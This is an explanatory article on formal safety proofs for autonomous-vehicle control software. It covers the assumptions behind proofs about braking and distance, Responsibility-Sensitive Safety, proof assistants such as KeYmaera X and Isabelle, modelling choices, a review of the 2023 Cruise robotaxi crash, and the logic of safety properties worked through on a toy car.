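# Formal safety proofs for autonomous-vehicle control software and the assumptions they rest on

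## What a proof about a driving controller is

A formal safety proof for an autonomous vehicle is a mathematical argument about its controller, the software that decides when to brake, accelerate or steer. It shows that the controller, as described by a mathematical model, never brings the vehicle into a state the model defines as unsafe, usually a collision. Such proofs belong to formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking hardware and software. Engineers have used formal methods on avionics, railways and nuclear plants, but the car industry has used them much less. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022), a doctoral thesis written at the driving-software company Zenseact, examines why.

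The proofs best suit rule-based control, where engineers write down explicitly what the car does in which circumstances. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) describes the field's shift from this towards neural networks that turn camera images straight into driving commands. Learned driving needs other verification techniques. Hand-written control is still in use, though. NVIDIA describes its software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end AI system for the core driving, with a "classical safety stack" running in parallel as a guardrail, a role well suited to rules simple enough to prove things about.

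### Sensing, planning, acting

Engineers usually divide automated driving into three stages. Sensing turns camera, radar and other signals into a description of the traffic, such as where the lanes are, how far away a lorry is and how fast it is moving. Planning decides what to do. Acting carries out the decision through the brakes, engine and steering. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) use this division in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They concentrate on sensing and planning because they think control theory already handles acting well.

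The rule-based controller is part of the planning stage. Selvaraj splits that stage into a manager that switches driving modes on and off, a nominal controller for ordinary driving, and a safety controller that takes over when a collision threatens. Most of the proofs about braking and distance concern the safety controller. It receives a description of the traffic and issues a command, so a proof about it doesn't cover how the traffic is sensed or how the brakes carry out the command.

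Everything outside those limits needs its own evidence, which can be hard to get. In *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024) point out that a vehicle contains many components from different, sometimes competing companies, some of which do not disclose how their parts work.

### The words a proof uses

The examples below all concern one car, driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a lorry that has stopped in its lane.

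| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The list of quantities the model uses to describe a moment | Gap 55 m, speed 20 m/s |
| Command | An instruction the controller can issue | Brake at 4 m/s² |
| Rule | A function that assigns a command to each state | Brake if the gap is 55 m or less, otherwise hold speed |
| Model | A mathematical description of the car, its surroundings and its controller | The car is a point on a line, and braking lowers its speed at a steady rate |
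| Assumption (or axiom) | A statement the proof takes as given and does not establish | The brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s² |
| Theorem | A statement that follows from the assumptions by logic | A car that starts braking in this state stops before the lorry |
| Proof assistant | A program, such as Isabelle, Lean or KeYmaera X, that checks every step of a proof | KeYmaera X leaves a goal open if the author forgot a case |

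Proof assistants have also been used outside driving. Ghalan and colleagues mention machine-checked proofs for CompCert, a C compiler, and seL4, the core of an operating system.

### The form of the theorem

The theorem about the lorry is simple enough to prove here. Let *v* be the car's speed, *d* the gap and *b* the braking rate. Assume that the lorry does not move, that the car starts braking at once and always brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and that the values of *v* and *d* are correct. Then the car stops short of the lorry whenever *d* is greater than *v*²/2*b*.

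Each metre of braking at rate *b* reduces *v*² by 2*b* and the gap *d* by one metre. So *v*² − 2*bd* stays constant while the car brakes at *b*, and falls if it brakes harder. It starts negative, because *d* was greater than *v*²/(2*b*), so it stays negative. If the car ever hit the lorry, *d* would be zero and *v*² would have to be negative, which is impossible. With *v* = 20 and *b* = 4 the threshold is 50 metres, so a car that starts braking at 55 metres stops at least five metres short of the lorry.

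A condition like this one, true at the start and preserved by every permitted step, is called an invariant. Finding the right invariant is often the hard part of a proof.

A real controller does not brake once. It reads the state, decides, lets the car move a little, and repeats. Selvaraj writes the safety theorem for such a loop in the logic that KeYmaera X uses:

`init → [(env; ctrl; plant)*] guarantee`

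Here *env* stands for the surroundings as the sensors report them, *ctrl* for the controller's decision and *plant* for the physical motion. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that if the starting conditions hold, every run of the loop that follows the model ends in a state where the guarantee is true. Since a run can stop after any number of rounds, the controller never reaches an unsafe state if these assumptions hold.

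The proof above is strong because it covers every speed and every gap at once, including ones that nobody has driven. A car can also check the inequality from its current gap and speed, even though the guarantee is about the future. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, treats this use of a present check to ensure future safety as a crucial feature of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's 2017 set of formal driving rules. The "safe distance" in RSS is a more elaborate version of the 50 metres.

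### How the theorem can be true and the car crash

Suppose wet leaves cover the road and the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², where the proof assumed at least 4. The car now needs 100 metres to stop but has only 55, so it hits the lorry at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h. The theorem is still true, because it applies only to cars whose brakes deliver at least 4 m/s². Selvaraj begins a chapter with a line by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who says that a proof shows that conclusions follow from premises, and that whether the premises are valid is "an entirely independent matter".

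Without assumptions, there is nothing to prove about safety in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it, and they show that no such action exists, since a car with other cars on every side can do nothing if they close in. They therefore aim to prove only that the car never *causes* an accident, so a car could satisfy the theorem and still be in a crash. Hasuo likewise says that it would be unrealistic to expect RSS to bring zero accidents. His proof about following another car excludes some physically possible events, such as a comet hitting the car in front and stopping it dead. A more ordinary case is the car in front running into a stationary lorry, which would also stop it faster than its brakes could.

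The statement someone proves can also differ from the plain-language requirement. One safety requirement in Selvaraj's thesis was that the controller should always request an acceleration that avoids collision with any object in front. The theorem that KeYmaera X checked was that the car never exceeds a critical speed at or beyond a critical position. It was an assumption that this critical speed and position prevent the collision.

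The model can also contain mistakes. Selvaraj and colleagues describe a faulty controller that never brakes but is still proved safe, because the obstacles in the model always move out of its way. Modellers write assumptions in this logic as tests that a run must pass, which allows a related error. The theorem covers only runs that pass, so if the tests are too strict, it covers no runs and its proof is vacuous. A proof assistant still accepts the proof, since every step is correct. Selvaraj and colleagues worked out conditions that rule out both errors, but someone has to think to check them.

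### Functional and nominal safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of car safety. Functional safety concerns hardware failures and software bugs. Nominal safety concerns whether the car's decisions are safe, assuming the hardware and software work without error. A brake computer that freezes is a functional failure, whereas a car that works as designed but pulls out in front of a bus has failed nominally.

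ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for functional safety, grades each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well someone could still avoid the harm. Selvaraj objects that this last factor presumes a human driver who can react, which makes it useless, or worse, for a car without one. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that no standard existed for the safety of a car's decisions. Since then, ISO 21448 has covered hazards that arise without a malfunction, and UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe in its setting. UL 4600 highly recommends formal methods as part of the evidence.

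A proof about a driving rule is evidence of nominal safety. It assumes that the code matches the rule and that the computer runs the code correctly. In practice, nominal and functional safety are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Selvaraj studied a software module that manages lane changes and had to satisfy one requirement, that the car change lanes only to the side it has indicated. Two verification tools each produced a sequence of events that broke the requirement, and reviews and simulation then confirmed a bug in the code. By Mobileye's definitions, a software bug is a functional safety matter, but this one led to a bad driving decision.

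### Proof and test miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving the car and counting crashes, the obvious alternative to a proof, would take far too long to show that it is safe. They put the probability of a fatal accident at 10⁻⁶ per hour of human driving, and they think society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a target inspired by airbags and aviation standards. Demonstrating that rate takes on the order of 10⁹ hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour.

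*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* uses a short lemma to argue against establishing safety by counting accident-free driving. Suppose a car has an accident with probability *p* in each hour and is driven for 1/*p* hours. The chance of seeing no accident is at least *e*⁻², about 13.5 per cent (for small *p* the exact value is nearer 37). An accident-free record of that length therefore cannot reliably distinguish this car from one that never crashes. If an engineer then changes one line of the planning code, the count starts again from zero. The paper argues that simulating the miles does not solve the problem, because a simulator that predicts one driving policy well may miss the odd behaviour of the next one.

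This is Mobileye's argument for proof, and Mobileye has a formal model to propose, but independent figures broadly support it. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car does no worse, it would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Mobileye's baseline for human drivers works out at roughly three times RAND's rate. However, RAND's formula applied to Mobileye's target gives about 90 billion miles, so Mobileye's figure of 30 billion is, if anything, low for that target.

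The argument is about deaths, however, because they are so rare. Kalra and Paddock noted that a few million miles could be enough for injuries and crashes if the cars performed perfectly, and later experience supports the general point. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, over about 50 million miles. Waymo still gives no separate result for deaths because it has too few miles for one. Its figures also pool many software versions, which the Mobileye argument would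 rule out. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly do this.

One contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected to RAND's framing because anyone releasing a car knows more about it than its mileage. The contributor and colleagues ask how much the driving adds to the confidence gained from earlier precautions. Even with this approach, strong claims remain hard to prove.

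None of this establishes that a proof can meet the 10⁻⁹ target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use proof only for planning. For sensing they rely on statistics from about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving. Recordings can test whether a car sees correctly, but they can't test planning in the same way because other drivers react to what the car does.

Ghalan and colleagues also want guarantees because fog varies continuously, so no test campaign can cover every possible strength. On one simulated road with 133 camera positions, just ten fog strengths at each position would give 10¹³³ combinations.

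### Ways of getting a proof

Most proofs about driving controllers use theorem proving, model checking or reachability analysis. In theorem proving, a person states the model and the claim and derives one from the other, usually with a proof assistant. This method can handle infinitely many states and continuous motion, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends the version for hybrid systems (models that mix software decisions with continuous motion) for precise reasoning about low-level control. Its drawback is the human effort it takes, much of which goes into finding invariants and missing assumptions. Model checking automatically explores the states of a simplified, usually finite, model and either confirms the claim or returns a counterexample. One of the tools found the lane-change bug this way. Model checking works less well as added detail makes the number of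 states explode. Reachability analysis estimates the set of all states the system could get into and checks that it contains no unsafe state. According to *D4+* (2025), a paper on finding dangerous driving manoeuvres, this can work even when the controller is learned.

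## How states, commands and time are modelled

A proof about a driving controller must first define what the state contains, which commands the controller can issue, and how one state leads to the next. A small example by Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore does all of this with three whole numbers.

### A vehicle in a crosswind

In *The use of a formal simulator*, Boyer, Green and Moore proved that a short control program keeps a vehicle on a straight course in a changing crosswind. Their model ignores forward travel. Its state consists of the wind speed *w*, the vehicle's distance *y* to one side of the line, and *v*, the sideways speed that the controller has built up so far. Time advances in sampling intervals. In each interval the wind changes by −1, 0 or 1, and the vehicle moves sideways by *v* plus the new wind speed. The controller then issues its command, a correction to *v* that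 depends only on which side of the line the vehicle is on now and which side it was on one interval earlier:

`change in v = −3 × sign(new y) + 2 × sign(old y)`

Here the sign is 1, 0 or −1. If the vehicle drifts off the line to the positive side, the controller subtracts 3 from *v*. If the vehicle is still on that side at the next reading, the controller subtracts another 1. Once the vehicle is back on the line, the controller adds 2 back.

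They proved two theorems about this loop. A vehicle that starts on the line in still air never gets more than 3 units away from it, whatever the wind does within its limits. If the wind holds steady for at least four intervals, the vehicle returns to the line and stays there for as long as the wind remains steady. For example, if the wind rises by 1 in each of four intervals and then stays constant, the vehicle's positions are 1, 0, 2 and 2 while the wind rises, then 1, −1, 2 and 0, and 0 from then on. The bound of 3 can't be tightened, since wind changes of 1, 0 and 1 take the vehicle to 1, −1 and 3.

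There are infinitely many wind histories, and *w* and *v* can both grow without limit, so the cases cannot be checked one at a time. But what happens to the vehicle next depends only on *y* and the sum *w* + *v*. The documentation for Imandra, an automated reasoning tool, reconstructs the proof and lists 13 "good" pairs of these two numbers, all with *y* between −3 and 3, including the starting state. Each pair has three possible wind changes, which makes 39 cases, and every case leads to a pair on the list, so the list is an invariant. When the documentation substitutes a faulty controller, Imandra returns a counterexample of three wind increases in a row.

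The result is sensitive to the limit on how much the wind can change. If the wind changes by 1, 0 and then 2, the vehicle ends up 4 units off the line. The model puts no limit on *v*, so the vehicle can match any wind, which no real vehicle could do. The state records positions only at the sampling moments, so the vehicle could swing out further between two readings without making the theorem false.

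*Vehicle* (2022), a later paper on connecting neural-network verifiers to proof assistants, makes the example more realistic, with a road 6 units wide and a position sensor that can be wrong by up to 0.25. The controller now compares the current sensor reading with the previous one, so the state needs a fourth entry, the latest reading. The controller is a neural network with over 20,000 nodes, which the paper acknowledges is more than the task needs.

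Daggitt et al. (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, model the same car in the proof assistant Agda. Their proof needs only one fact about the network, that its correction lies within 1.25 of the previous reading minus twice the current one. With perfect readings, a correction equal to that difference would bring the car back to the centre at the next step if the wind stayed constant. The wind can shift by 1, so the car stays within 3 units of the centre if the correction would bring it within 2 units under a constant wind. Sensor errors can account for 0.75 of those 2 units, 0.25 from the previous reading and twice 0.25 from the current one, which leaves 1.25.

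### Straightening a curved road

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove their results for straight lanes, then convert lanes that bend or change width into straight ones. They draw a smooth curve of straight pieces and arcs along the centre of the lane and give every point in the lane two coordinates. The first is its distance along the curve, and the second is its distance to the side as a fraction of the lane's width, from −1/2 at one edge to 1/2 at the other. Each point's coordinates are unique as long as the lane is no wider than half the radius of any bend, which they say holds for any practical road. The conversion preserves which car is behind another and which is on the left.

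Measuring sideways position in lane widths sensibly avoids counting a car as making a sideways manoeuvre when it follows the edge of a widening lane. The car gets further from the centre, but its sideways coordinate remains 1/2.

Distances along the lane refer to the centre line, but a car near the edge drives a slightly different distance. On a bend of 50 metres radius, the outer edge of a lane 3.5 metres wide is 3.5 per cent longer than the centre line, so a car there has to brake at 4.14 m/s² to achieve 4 m/s² in lane coordinates. At a radius of 10 metres it has to brake at 4.7 m/s². The braking assumption has to allow for this difference. The conversion to lane coordinates also depends on the car having the right curve for the lane.

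### Commands and the motion between them

In the crosswind example a command changes the vehicle's speed at once. Models of cars usually let a command change the acceleration instead. Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, do this in a version of RSS for the proof assistant Isabelle. Their rule allows a set of accelerations in each state. The car picks one, *a*, and holds it for an interval Δ*t*, after which its position and speed are:

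`x′ = x + v·Δt + a·Δt²/2`
`v′ = v + a·Δt`

In this model, position and speed change continuously but acceleration can jump, whereas real brakes take time to build up force. Suppose the car approaching the stopped lorry at 20 m/s took 0.4 seconds to increase its braking rate steadily to 4 m/s². It would need almost 54 metres to stop, instead of the model's 50. From 55 metres it would still stop in time, but with a margin of about one metre rather than the five given by the theorem.

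At 20 m/s a car covers 10 metres in half a second, so a model that computed positions only every half second could miss a collision between two cars on crossing roads. Crisafulli and colleagues avoid this by not fixing the time step Δ*t*. A process they call Maxwell's demon picks any positive interval, normally much shorter than the reaction time, and collects the states of all the cars at its end. The proof must hold for every choice of interval, so it covers every moment at which a collision might happen.

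KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for hybrid systems, models continuous motion with differential equations. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) uses it for robots that steer and brake among obstacles. In the paper's models, time passes only while the equations of motion run. The equations can stop after any duration, so a safety proof covers every moment of the motion. Decisions take no time unless the modeller adds a delay.

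### Information that arrives late

RSS, in its 2017 form, computes the safe distance as if every car always had an exact, current reading of every other car's speed. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption. It describes traffic with a position signal, a function that gives each car's place at every moment, and adds a delay signal. For any moment and any pair of cars, the delay signal gives the slightly earlier time from which one car's information about the other dates. The lag can vary between pairs and over time, but never exceeds the response time. If a car ahead is braking at 8 m/s² and the information about it is half a second old, the car is already 4 m/s slower than the latest reading.

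The safe distance in a given stretch of traffic depends on the delays, so it has infinitely many possible values, and a proof has to cover them all. Roohi and colleagues treat measurement error separately, by requiring the claim to hold also for every position signal close to the true one. They wrote the model as a challenge for automatic verification tools, and they list nine that could not express it in 2018. They thought a general-purpose proof assistant such as Lean could state it easily.

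Crisafulli and colleagues allow commands that change acceleration suddenly. The Isabelle benchmark rules these out because it requires a position signal to have a definite acceleration at every moment, and there is none at the instant of a jump. Crisafulli and colleagues say the two views can be made mathematically equivalent, since theirs covers all intervals and all available accelerations, but someone would have to do that work before carrying a theorem from one model to the other.

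### How much of the world the state holds

*Modelling and Proving Safety in Autonomous Cars Scenarios in HOL-CSP* (Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, 2021) addresses the concern that a state always omits something. Its record for a road user has fields for position, speed and acceleration, plus a field called "more" whose contents are unspecified. Later extensions can fill that field with new data, and theorems proved while it was unspecified still hold. The first extension adds the range of accelerations available to a vehicle and the space it occupies.

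Adding new fields to a record does not change what existing theorems prove about the old ones. The report defines a collision as two road users coming within some distance ε of each other, and sets ε to zero where it models cars as points. If the cars' bodies are later added to the record, a theorem proved with ε at zero remains true, but it still shows only that two points never coincide. Two cars whose centres are 3 metres apart would satisfy it even if their bodies overlapped.

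In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) represent the map as a graph to make the state manageable. The graph's edges have lengths, so a position is an edge plus a distance along it. A vehicle's state contains its position, route and speed, and the speed limit at that position. A traffic light's state includes its colour and the time until it changes. A vehicle's controller receives information only about what lies within a visibility zone, which shrinks in bends and bad weather.

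Bozga and Sifakis sort everything a controller can receive into three types of "driving configuration". In a road configuration, no junction is in view and the car only has to deal with what is ahead on its route. In a merging configuration, its route joins one where other vehicles have priority. In a crossing configuration, its route cuts through a junction that other vehicles can enter. They argue that the critical cases involve at most two other vehicles, one approaching the point of conflict and one just beyond it. They prove that if the car is safe in each type of configuration, and some simple timing conditions hold when it moves from one to the next, then it is safe for the whole journey.

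This is a large gain because nobody has to enumerate traffic scenarios. But it depends on every real situation being one of the three situations, and on the perception module describing the situation correctly, which the paper assumes. The paper's state contains only vehicles and signals, not pedestrians.

### Simplifications that keep a proof valid and ones that can break it

All of these models differ from reality, and whether a difference matters depends on whether the model still allows everything that can really happen. An over-approximation does, along with some things that can't happen, while an idealisation leaves out something that can.

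A safety theorem covers exactly those real drives that match some run of the model, so it does not cover the drive on wet leaves. Including runs that could not happen in reality does not invalidate the theorem. The crosswind model over-approximates reality by letting the wind grow to any speed. It also forbids the wind to change by more than 1 at a time, which is an idealisation wherever real gusts are sharper.

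Mitsch and colleagues deliberately over-approximate, letting obstacles move in any continuous way up to a top speed and sensors return any value within an error range. Engineers can later fit a better sensor without necessarily repeating the proof, because the existing proof already covers its readings.

Over-approximation can make a model less useful. RSS needs a value for how hard the car in front might brake, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that an infinite value would be the most cautious choice. The car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Over-approximation also doesn't help prove that the car *can* do something, such as get through a junction, because the run that succeeds in the model might be impossible in reality.

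Six simplifications are common in driving models. In their plain form all six are idealisations, but a modeller can often replace them with an over-approximation:

| Simplification | What it leaves out | A version that covers more than reality |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles are points | Bodies can touch while their centres are metres apart | Require a gap at least as large as the bodies |
| Braking is instant | Force takes time to build up | Count the build-up as response time, during which the model lets the car speed up |
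| Tyres never slip | The car may stop late or slide sideways | Assume weaker braking, which covers the late stop but not the slide |
| Nobody reverses | The car ahead may roll back down a hill | Allow backward motion and add a safe distance for cars moving towards each other, as RSS does later |
| The car has perfect knowledge of its lane | The map or the lane detection may be wrong | Require safety for every lane position within an error bound |
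| The set of objects is fixed | A child may run out from behind a van | Assume something unseen at the edge of view, moving at top speed |

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) models two cars, but its neural controller also receives the states of up to three more. The proof covers the extra cars by assuming that each car is slower than the next one ahead of it. This assumption fails as soon as traffic ahead starts to bunch up, which is when the safety guarantee matters most for the following car.

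Sorting simplifications this way takes knowledge of roads and cars, which a proof assistant does not have.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres along the street. The technical account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of Exponent's analysis with the state regulator.

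The woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. Until then the taxi's software had tracked both of them correctly. It had compared their predicted paths with its own route but had not checked whether they might collide with each other. After the Nissan hit her, the tracking became intermittent. The taxi sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before impact, struck her at 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped.

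Just before the taxi hit the woman, only her raised leg was in view of the lidars, the laser scanners that the collision system relied on. The system placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a pull-over to the outermost lane, a manoeuvre meant to get the car out of traffic. The taxi was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was labelled wrongly on the map, so the software did not accept the spot. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, the taxi set off again with the woman underneath and reached 12 km/h. It stopped only because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never classified or tracked her after the impact.

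Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so in the terms used earlier this was a failure of nominal safety. The taxi's design contained both kinds of simplification. After a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person. Because of this over-approximation, Exponent concluded that the failure to recognise her as a pedestrian did not contribute to the second movement. The software made no such allowance for error in her position, and acted on one wrong location as though it were certain.

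Exponent thought the taxi perhaps could not have avoided hitting her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, replies that by Exponent's own calculation the taxi would have missed her if it had begun braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. That argument is weak by itself because it allows no time for detecting her. His better argument is that almost three seconds before its own impact, the taxi had data on her standing in a live traffic lane and on the Nissan hitting her, and could have treated either as a warning. There is no such dispute about the second movement, since Exponent itself wrote that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

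No published formal proof is known to have covered Cruise's system, so the crash does not refute any theorem. But a safety proof for the pull-over could have been correct and still failed to protect the pedestrian. Such a proof would show that the car touches nothing listed in the state, and the state did not list her at her actual position. The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". As Koopman notes, the term refers to a stable stop and does not guarantee that the risk is minimal.

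Cruise updated the software and filed a recall in November 2023. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed at least a remote operator's approval before moving, because it had recent evidence that someone had been hit and then lost from tracking. A modeller could get a similar effect by keeping a lost person in the state and treating every position consistent with the last reading as possible, including under the car. The car would then sometimes have to stand still in a live lane because its tracker had lost someone who was safely on the pavement.

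## The properties that can be proved

A controller described as "provably safe" may come with a proof that its control rule never chooses an unsafe command, or only with a much weaker proof that a safe rule exists. A car model small enough to check by hand shows how the possible theorems differ.

### A toy car

The car drives towards a stationary obstacle. The car's state consists of the gap *g* to the obstacle, which is a whole number, and the speed *v*, which is 0, 1 or 2. Braking lowers the speed by 1, holding keeps it the same and accelerating raises it by 1, except that braking at speed 0 and accelerating at speed 2 leave it unchanged. The car then moves, and the new gap is *g* minus the new speed. A negative gap is a collision. For example, accelerating from gap 3 and speed 1, written (3, 1), leads to (1, 2).

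Suppose for now that a command is acceptable if it causes no collision in the next step. The distance the car moves in that step equals its new speed, so the new speed must not exceed the gap.

Write *A(s, c)* for "command *c* is acceptable in state *s*", *r* for a rule, and *E(s, c)* for "the control envelope permits *c* in *s*". The sign ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and → means "if … then". Four properties then look like this:

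| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | `∀s ∀c A(s, c)` | Every command is acceptable in every state |
| (b) | `∀s A(s, r(s))` | This particular rule always gives an acceptable command |
| (c) | `∃r ∀s A(s, r(s))` | Some rule always gives an acceptable command |
| (d) | `∀s ∀c (E(s, c) → A(s, c))` | Every command inside the envelope is acceptable |

Property (a) is false for the toy car, because holding speed at (1, 2) causes a collision. If it were true, commands picked at random would work as well as a controller. A proof of property (a) for any car is therefore a reason to suspect that the model is wrong.

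Whether property (b) holds depends on the rule. "Always hold speed" fails at (1, 2). "Always brake" collides only from (0, 2), where braking still leaves a speed of 1. Every other command also collides from there, so no rule satisfies (b) over all states, and a theorem that proves (b) has to exclude at least that state.

### Safe for one step and safe for good

Leaving out (0, 2) is not enough, because a rule that holds speed at (2, 2) still passes the one-step test. Holding speed there closes the gap without a collision, but it takes the car to (0, 2), where even braking leads to a crash.

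The cure is to ask how far the car travels if it brakes from now on. From speed *v* it moves *v* − 1, then *v* − 2, and so on down to 0, which adds up to *v*(*v* − 1)/2. "Always brake" is therefore safe from every state with

`g ≥ v(v − 1)/2`

and this condition is an invariant of the rule. If it holds and the speed is at least 1, braking gives the speed *v* − 1 and the gap *g* − (*v* − 1). That gap is at least *v*(*v* − 1)/2 − (*v* − 1), which equals (*v* − 1)(*v* − 2)/2, and this is the same condition for the new speed. At speed 0 nothing changes. Since *v*(*v* − 1)/2 is never negative, the gap isn't either.

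A stricter definition of "acceptable" follows. A command is acceptable for good if the state it leads to satisfies the invariant, so that the car can still stop afterwards. The two definitions ask for these gaps:

| New speed | Gap needed to avoid a collision in this step | Gap needed to be able to stop afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

They differ in only one case, a new speed of 2 at a gap of 2. On a real road the difference is far larger. The car approaching the stopped lorry at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop. At a gap of 15 metres it could hold its speed for half a second without hitting the lorry, but a collision is already certain.

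### When a safe rule exists

Property (c) follows from something that looks weaker, namely that each state has some acceptable command:

`∀s ∃c A(s, c)`

Choosing one acceptable command for each state gives a rule. In the toy car, braking is acceptable in every state that satisfies the invariant, so each of those states has at least one command to choose.

A proof of (c) need not provide the rule. Someone can prove that a state has an acceptable command by assuming that it has none and deriving a contradiction, which shows that a command exists without identifying it. This hardly matters for the toy car, because a program can try all three commands and keep one that passes the test. But a real car has a continuous range of accelerations and steering angles, and whether a command is acceptable may depend on everything that could happen afterwards. The rule then exists as a mathematical function,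 but there may be no known way to compute it, let alone many times a second. In constructive logics, a proof that something exists contains a method for finding it, but that method can still be too slow for a car.

Going from commands to a rule also assumes that the rule can use the whole state, but a controller receives only sensor readings. If two states give the same reading, the controller has to issue the same command in both, so that command must be acceptable in both.

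If the toy car only has to avoid collisions, it doesn't have this problem, because "always brake" doesn't use a sensor. Suppose, however, that the car must also make progress, so that a stationary car with a gap of at least 1 has to start moving. Accelerating is then the only acceptable command at (1, 0), while at (0, 0) it causes a collision. Each state has an acceptable command, but if the sensor rounds a gap of 1 down to 0, both states give the same reading and no rule based on that reading can be right in both.

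On real roads, safety requirements alone can produce the same conflict. A car standing on a railway crossing has to drive off it, and a car just short of the crossing has to stop, so a position error of a few metres can leave no safe command. A proof can still succeed when sensing is incomplete. The crosswind controller has no access to the wind speed, but its proof succeeds because the states it cannot tell apart share a suitable correction. Storing past readings also helps, because two states with the same current reading may have had different readings a moment ago.

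### Control envelopes

A rule fixes one command per state, which is often more than a safety proof needs. Engineers tuning a car for comfort or speed want to choose among the safe commands and change their choice without redoing the proof. Property (d) allows this. For the toy car, the envelope could allow speed 1 only with a gap of at least 1, and speed 2 only with a gap of at least 3. Any controller that stays inside the envelope is safe if it starts in a state that satisfies the invariant.

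(d) reduces to (a) when the envelope permits every command, and to (b) when it permits exactly one command per state. Most useful envelopes lie in between. The RSS theorem also takes this form, covering every acceleration that the RSS rules permit.

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) describe control envelopes as families of safe controllers and use them to monitor unverified controllers. A person supplies a sketch containing the envelope's desired shape, the possible commands and the differential equations of motion, and the algorithm fills in the missing conditions. The algorithm is designed to keep the envelope as flexible as possible, because a tight envelope would keep interfering with a controller that was driving well.

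An envelope that permits no commands satisfies (d), because it has no permitted command that could be unsafe. A proof of (d) therefore has to come with a second proof, that the envelope contains at least one command in every state the car can reach. The toy envelope meets this condition because it always permits braking.

### Box and diamond

The formulas so far speak of one step at a time. Differential dynamic logic, the logic behind KeYmaera X, can express claims about whole drives. It describes the car and its surroundings as a program, usually written α, which may have many possible runs because the wind, the traffic or the controller can do different things. Two kinds of bracket then say which runs a claim is about:

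- `[α]P` means that P is true after all runs of α.
- `⟨α⟩P` means that P is true after some run of α.

Each can be defined from the other, since P holds after some run exactly when "not P" does not hold after every run. Programs are built from smaller ones. `α; β` runs α and then β, `α ∪ β` runs one or the other, and `α*` repeats α any number of times, including zero. The test `?Q` lets a run continue if Q is true and discards it otherwise. The assignment `x := *` gives *x* an arbitrary value, so `x := *; ?Q` gives *x* any value for which Q holds.

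For the toy car, let *brake*, *hold* and *accelerate* stand for the programs that carry out one command and the motion after it. At (2, 2) the formula `[hold] g ≥ 0` is true and `[hold; brake] g ≥ 0` is false, which is the difference between one-step and lasting safety. Property (a), for a given state and a single step, is `[brake ∪ hold ∪ accelerate] g ≥ 0`. Replacing the box with a diamond gives the claim that some command avoids a collision, which is true at (2, 2) and false at (0, 2). The theorem about braking is

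`g ≥ v(v − 1)/2 → [brake*] g ≥ 0`

The box covers every moment of the drive, while a diamond requires only that some run end with the property true. At (0, 2) the formula `⟨(brake ∪ hold ∪ accelerate)*⟩ g ≥ 0` is true even though the car is about to crash, because zero rounds count as a run and g is already 0.

A formula can combine diamonds and boxes. "The controller can pick a command that keeps the car in the safe set however the motion turns out" needs a diamond for the choice of command and a box for the motion. This matters when the same braking command can produce more or less braking.

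### Assumptions that prove too much

Suppose a modeller adds to the toy car the axiom that the gap is always at least 2. No new speed exceeds 2, so no command can make the gap negative. Under the one-step definition, every command is therefore acceptable in every state. This proves (a), and a proof assistant will accept the proof.

The theorem is true of every state with a gap of at least 2, but nothing keeps the car in those states. For example, holding speed at (2, 2) leaves a gap of 0, which breaks the axiom. The theorem therefore gives no protection beyond the first step.

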